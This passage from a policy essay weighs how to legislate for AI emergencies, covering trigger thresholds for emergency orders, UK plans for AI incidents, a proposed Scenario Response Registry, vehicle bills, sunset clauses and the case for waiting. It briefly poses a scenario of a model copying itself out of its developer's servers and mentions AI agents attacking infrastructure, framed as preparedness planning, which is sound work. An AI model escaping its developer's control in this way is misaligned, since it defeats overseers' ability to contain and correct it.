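| Dangerous incidents that lead to an order | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Harmless incidents that lead to an order | 20 of 995 | 1 of 995 |

With the loose trigger, five out of six orders are false alarms. If each false alarm costs $100 million, the loose trigger costs $1.9 billion more in false alarms but catches two more real emergencies. It is therefore worth having if a missed emergency costs more than about $950 million, which is close to California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage.

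These figures are invented, and they don't account for the effect of repeated false alarms on the power. Mengesha points out that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standards. It is probably best to have more than one trigger. Weak evidence could justify an order to preserve logs and answer questions, which imposes little burden, while suspending a widely used model would require much stronger evidence.

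The British government objected on different grounds, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC story summarised in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is right about an agent attacking British hospitals from a server abroad, but less convincing about one that a British water company has installed in its own control room. Yet a week earlier, ministers had been exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026).

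### Staff, agencies and plans filed in advance

A warning needs a recipient who knows what to do with it. OpenAI's warning about Medicare sat unnoticed for more than a day in an inbox for public tip-offs. Naming a contact point would have taken almost no effort and required no law.

Britain has done more of this than most governments. According to Narayan's statement of 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, who test advanced models before release. In two pilot programmes, government cyber experts used frontier AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments. The statement also announced work on a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that such an incident could spread faster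 and wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The plan is at an early stage, so it's too soon to say whether it would work.

Governments can't prepare alone, because the developer controls the model, a cloud company may run it, and a hospital or power company may depend on it. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to coordinate them. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a developer's servers but then doing nothing obvious. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, such as a developer planning to shut down a model that a hospital's emergency plan relies on.

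Companies that file good plans could get easier access to government contracts. Alternatively, companies could post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Mengesha's minimum version needs a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

The argument draws on laboratory games about climate change in which players contribute money to avoid crossing a disastrous threshold. When the players don't know where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate. Mengesha thinks this happens because each player becomes less confident that the others will pay. The registry, which is still a proposal, could help with that, but it would not show where the dangerous threshold for AI lies, which is what the players in the games didn't know. Companies might also file impressive plans they don't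 intend to follow, as Mengesha acknowledges.

### Attaching the text to a bill that must pass

A finished bill still needs a place on the legislative calendar. In the United States, members of Congress often try to attach unrelated measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. The 2021 act included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinated federal AI research. Trump vetoed the defence bill for other reasons, and Congress overrode the veto, which it would be very unlikely to have done for an AI research bill alone.

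The annual defence bill suits small, agreed measures better than disputed ones. A few senior members negotiate the final text in private, and they tend to drop an addition if the committee that normally handles the subject opposes it. In late 2025, House leaders tried to use the bill to preempt state AI laws and gave up. An incident-reporting rule that both parties on the Commerce Committee had approved beforehand would have a better chance. The bill usually passes in December, which also leaves time to respond to an alarm raised that autumn.

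In 2026, Britain's government used a similar vehicle, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it had introduced in November 2025 (*Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* factsheets, 2025). On 19 October 2026 it tabled an amendment on AI, leaving the details to secondary legislation after consultation (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). It would apply when a model's developer counts as a critical supplier to an essential service, such as an energy company. The amendment is much narrower than the frontier law Labour promised in 2024, but it is the closest Britain has come to binding rules for these developers.

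Smith complains that the government added the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, when Parliament had perhaps one day to examine it. The criticism is fair, and it applies to vehicle bills in general, because they save time partly by skipping hearings in which somebody might have found a mistake.

### The quality of laws made in a crisis

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the standard American example of a law written in a panic. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had disguised $3.8 billion of expenses. President George W. Bush signed the act on 30 July, after the House passed it 423–3 and the Senate 99–0. The act created a regulator for auditors, made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, and required companies to test their internal financial controls and have an auditor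 check the result.

In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the legal scholar Roberta Romano argued that existing research gave little reason to expect several of the act's main rules to work, and that Congress had barely looked at that research. The Securities and Exchange Commission also greatly underestimated the cost of the rule on internal controls. It had expected an average company to spend about $91,000 a year, but a 2005 survey of mostly large companies put the first-year average above $4 million.

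Defenders such as the legal scholar John Coates replied that the costs would fall as companies and auditors gained experience, and that better audits have real benefits that are hard to measure. Costs did fall after 2007, when regulators let auditors concentrate on the main risks. People still disagree about whether the act was worth its cost overall. The treatment of small companies supports Romano more clearly, since regulators repeatedly postponed the auditor's check for them and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

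Romano's criticism is a problem for anyone who recommends drafting in advance, because reformers had promoted several of the disputed rules for years before the scandals created a chance to enact them. Having a text ready helps legislators pass a law sooner but does not necessarily make it better, and it may tempt sponsors to present an old proposal as the answer to whatever has just happened. Drafters can reduce this risk by testing each part against several imagined accidents, as with the trigger above, and by recording in advance which accidents it would not prevent.

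### Sunset clauses

The usual remedy for hasty law is a sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Romano recommended sunset clauses for financial laws passed in a crisis. By the expiry date, legislators should be calmer and have evidence of how the law works.

Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. By then agencies were using the powers, and legislators did not want to be blamed for another attack. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons expired after ten years because its supporters no longer had the votes to renew it. A law on sharing information about cyber threats lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, during a government shutdown unrelated to the law.

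A sunset clause tends to remove laws whose opponents are organised and keep laws that a powerful agency wants. Expiry is a serious risk for frontier AI rules because they would have rich opponents. That risk is easier to accept for an emergency order restricting a particular model than for the office that collects incident reports, because the office's records become more useful each year. For technical rules, such as a threshold of 10^26 operations, a compulsory review is probably enough, though an outdated threshold can stay in force if nobody reads the review.

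### The case for waiting

Some critics think it is a mistake to legislate before anyone understands the problem. In *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, Frazier, a law fellow in Texas, warns of "zombie laws" that stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. One rule requires truck drivers to put warning triangles around a parked truck, so driverless trucks can't comply. Another required food companies to label sesame, and many responded by adding sesame to more foods. Because nobody can predict how today's rules will influence AI's development, Frazier asks legislators for "regulatory humility" and wants laws to include ways to test rules and end bad ones.

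Regulation may also delay access to useful technology. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI in which companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so such a law can't have caused the British delays.

Besides sunset clauses, Frazier recommends randomised trials, in which some AI developers follow one set of testing rules and others follow another. That could work for thousands of employers using hiring tools, but there are too few frontier developers for a trial to produce much evidence. Frazier also wants "sunrise" clauses, which prevent a law from taking effect until the agency has staff and companies know what to do. The European Commission's original plan to tie its high-risk duties to the standards was similar, but it also set final dates. Without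 a final date, a sunrise clause would let opponents block a law by denying its agency funding.

Waiting for evidence before legislating makes sense only if the evidence will become available. Much of the evidence about AI incidents is in developers' logs, and developers have reasons not to share it. A small law passed in a calm period can make more of it available by requiring reports, protecting employees who speak up and paying for staff who can read the logs. Such a law would impose little burden even if the danger turned out to be exaggerated, and if the danger is real, the government would have a few years of records and some trained staff by the time it needs a stricter law.

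The main risk of a small law is that politicians treat it as the whole answer. The state may also collect the wrong evidence under it, as California apparently did under SB 53 when it decided that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable. But California already has an office that receives reports, and legislators can lower the reporting threshold by amending a definition. A state without a reporting law would have to choose an agency, hire its staff and write its rules while the policy window was closing.
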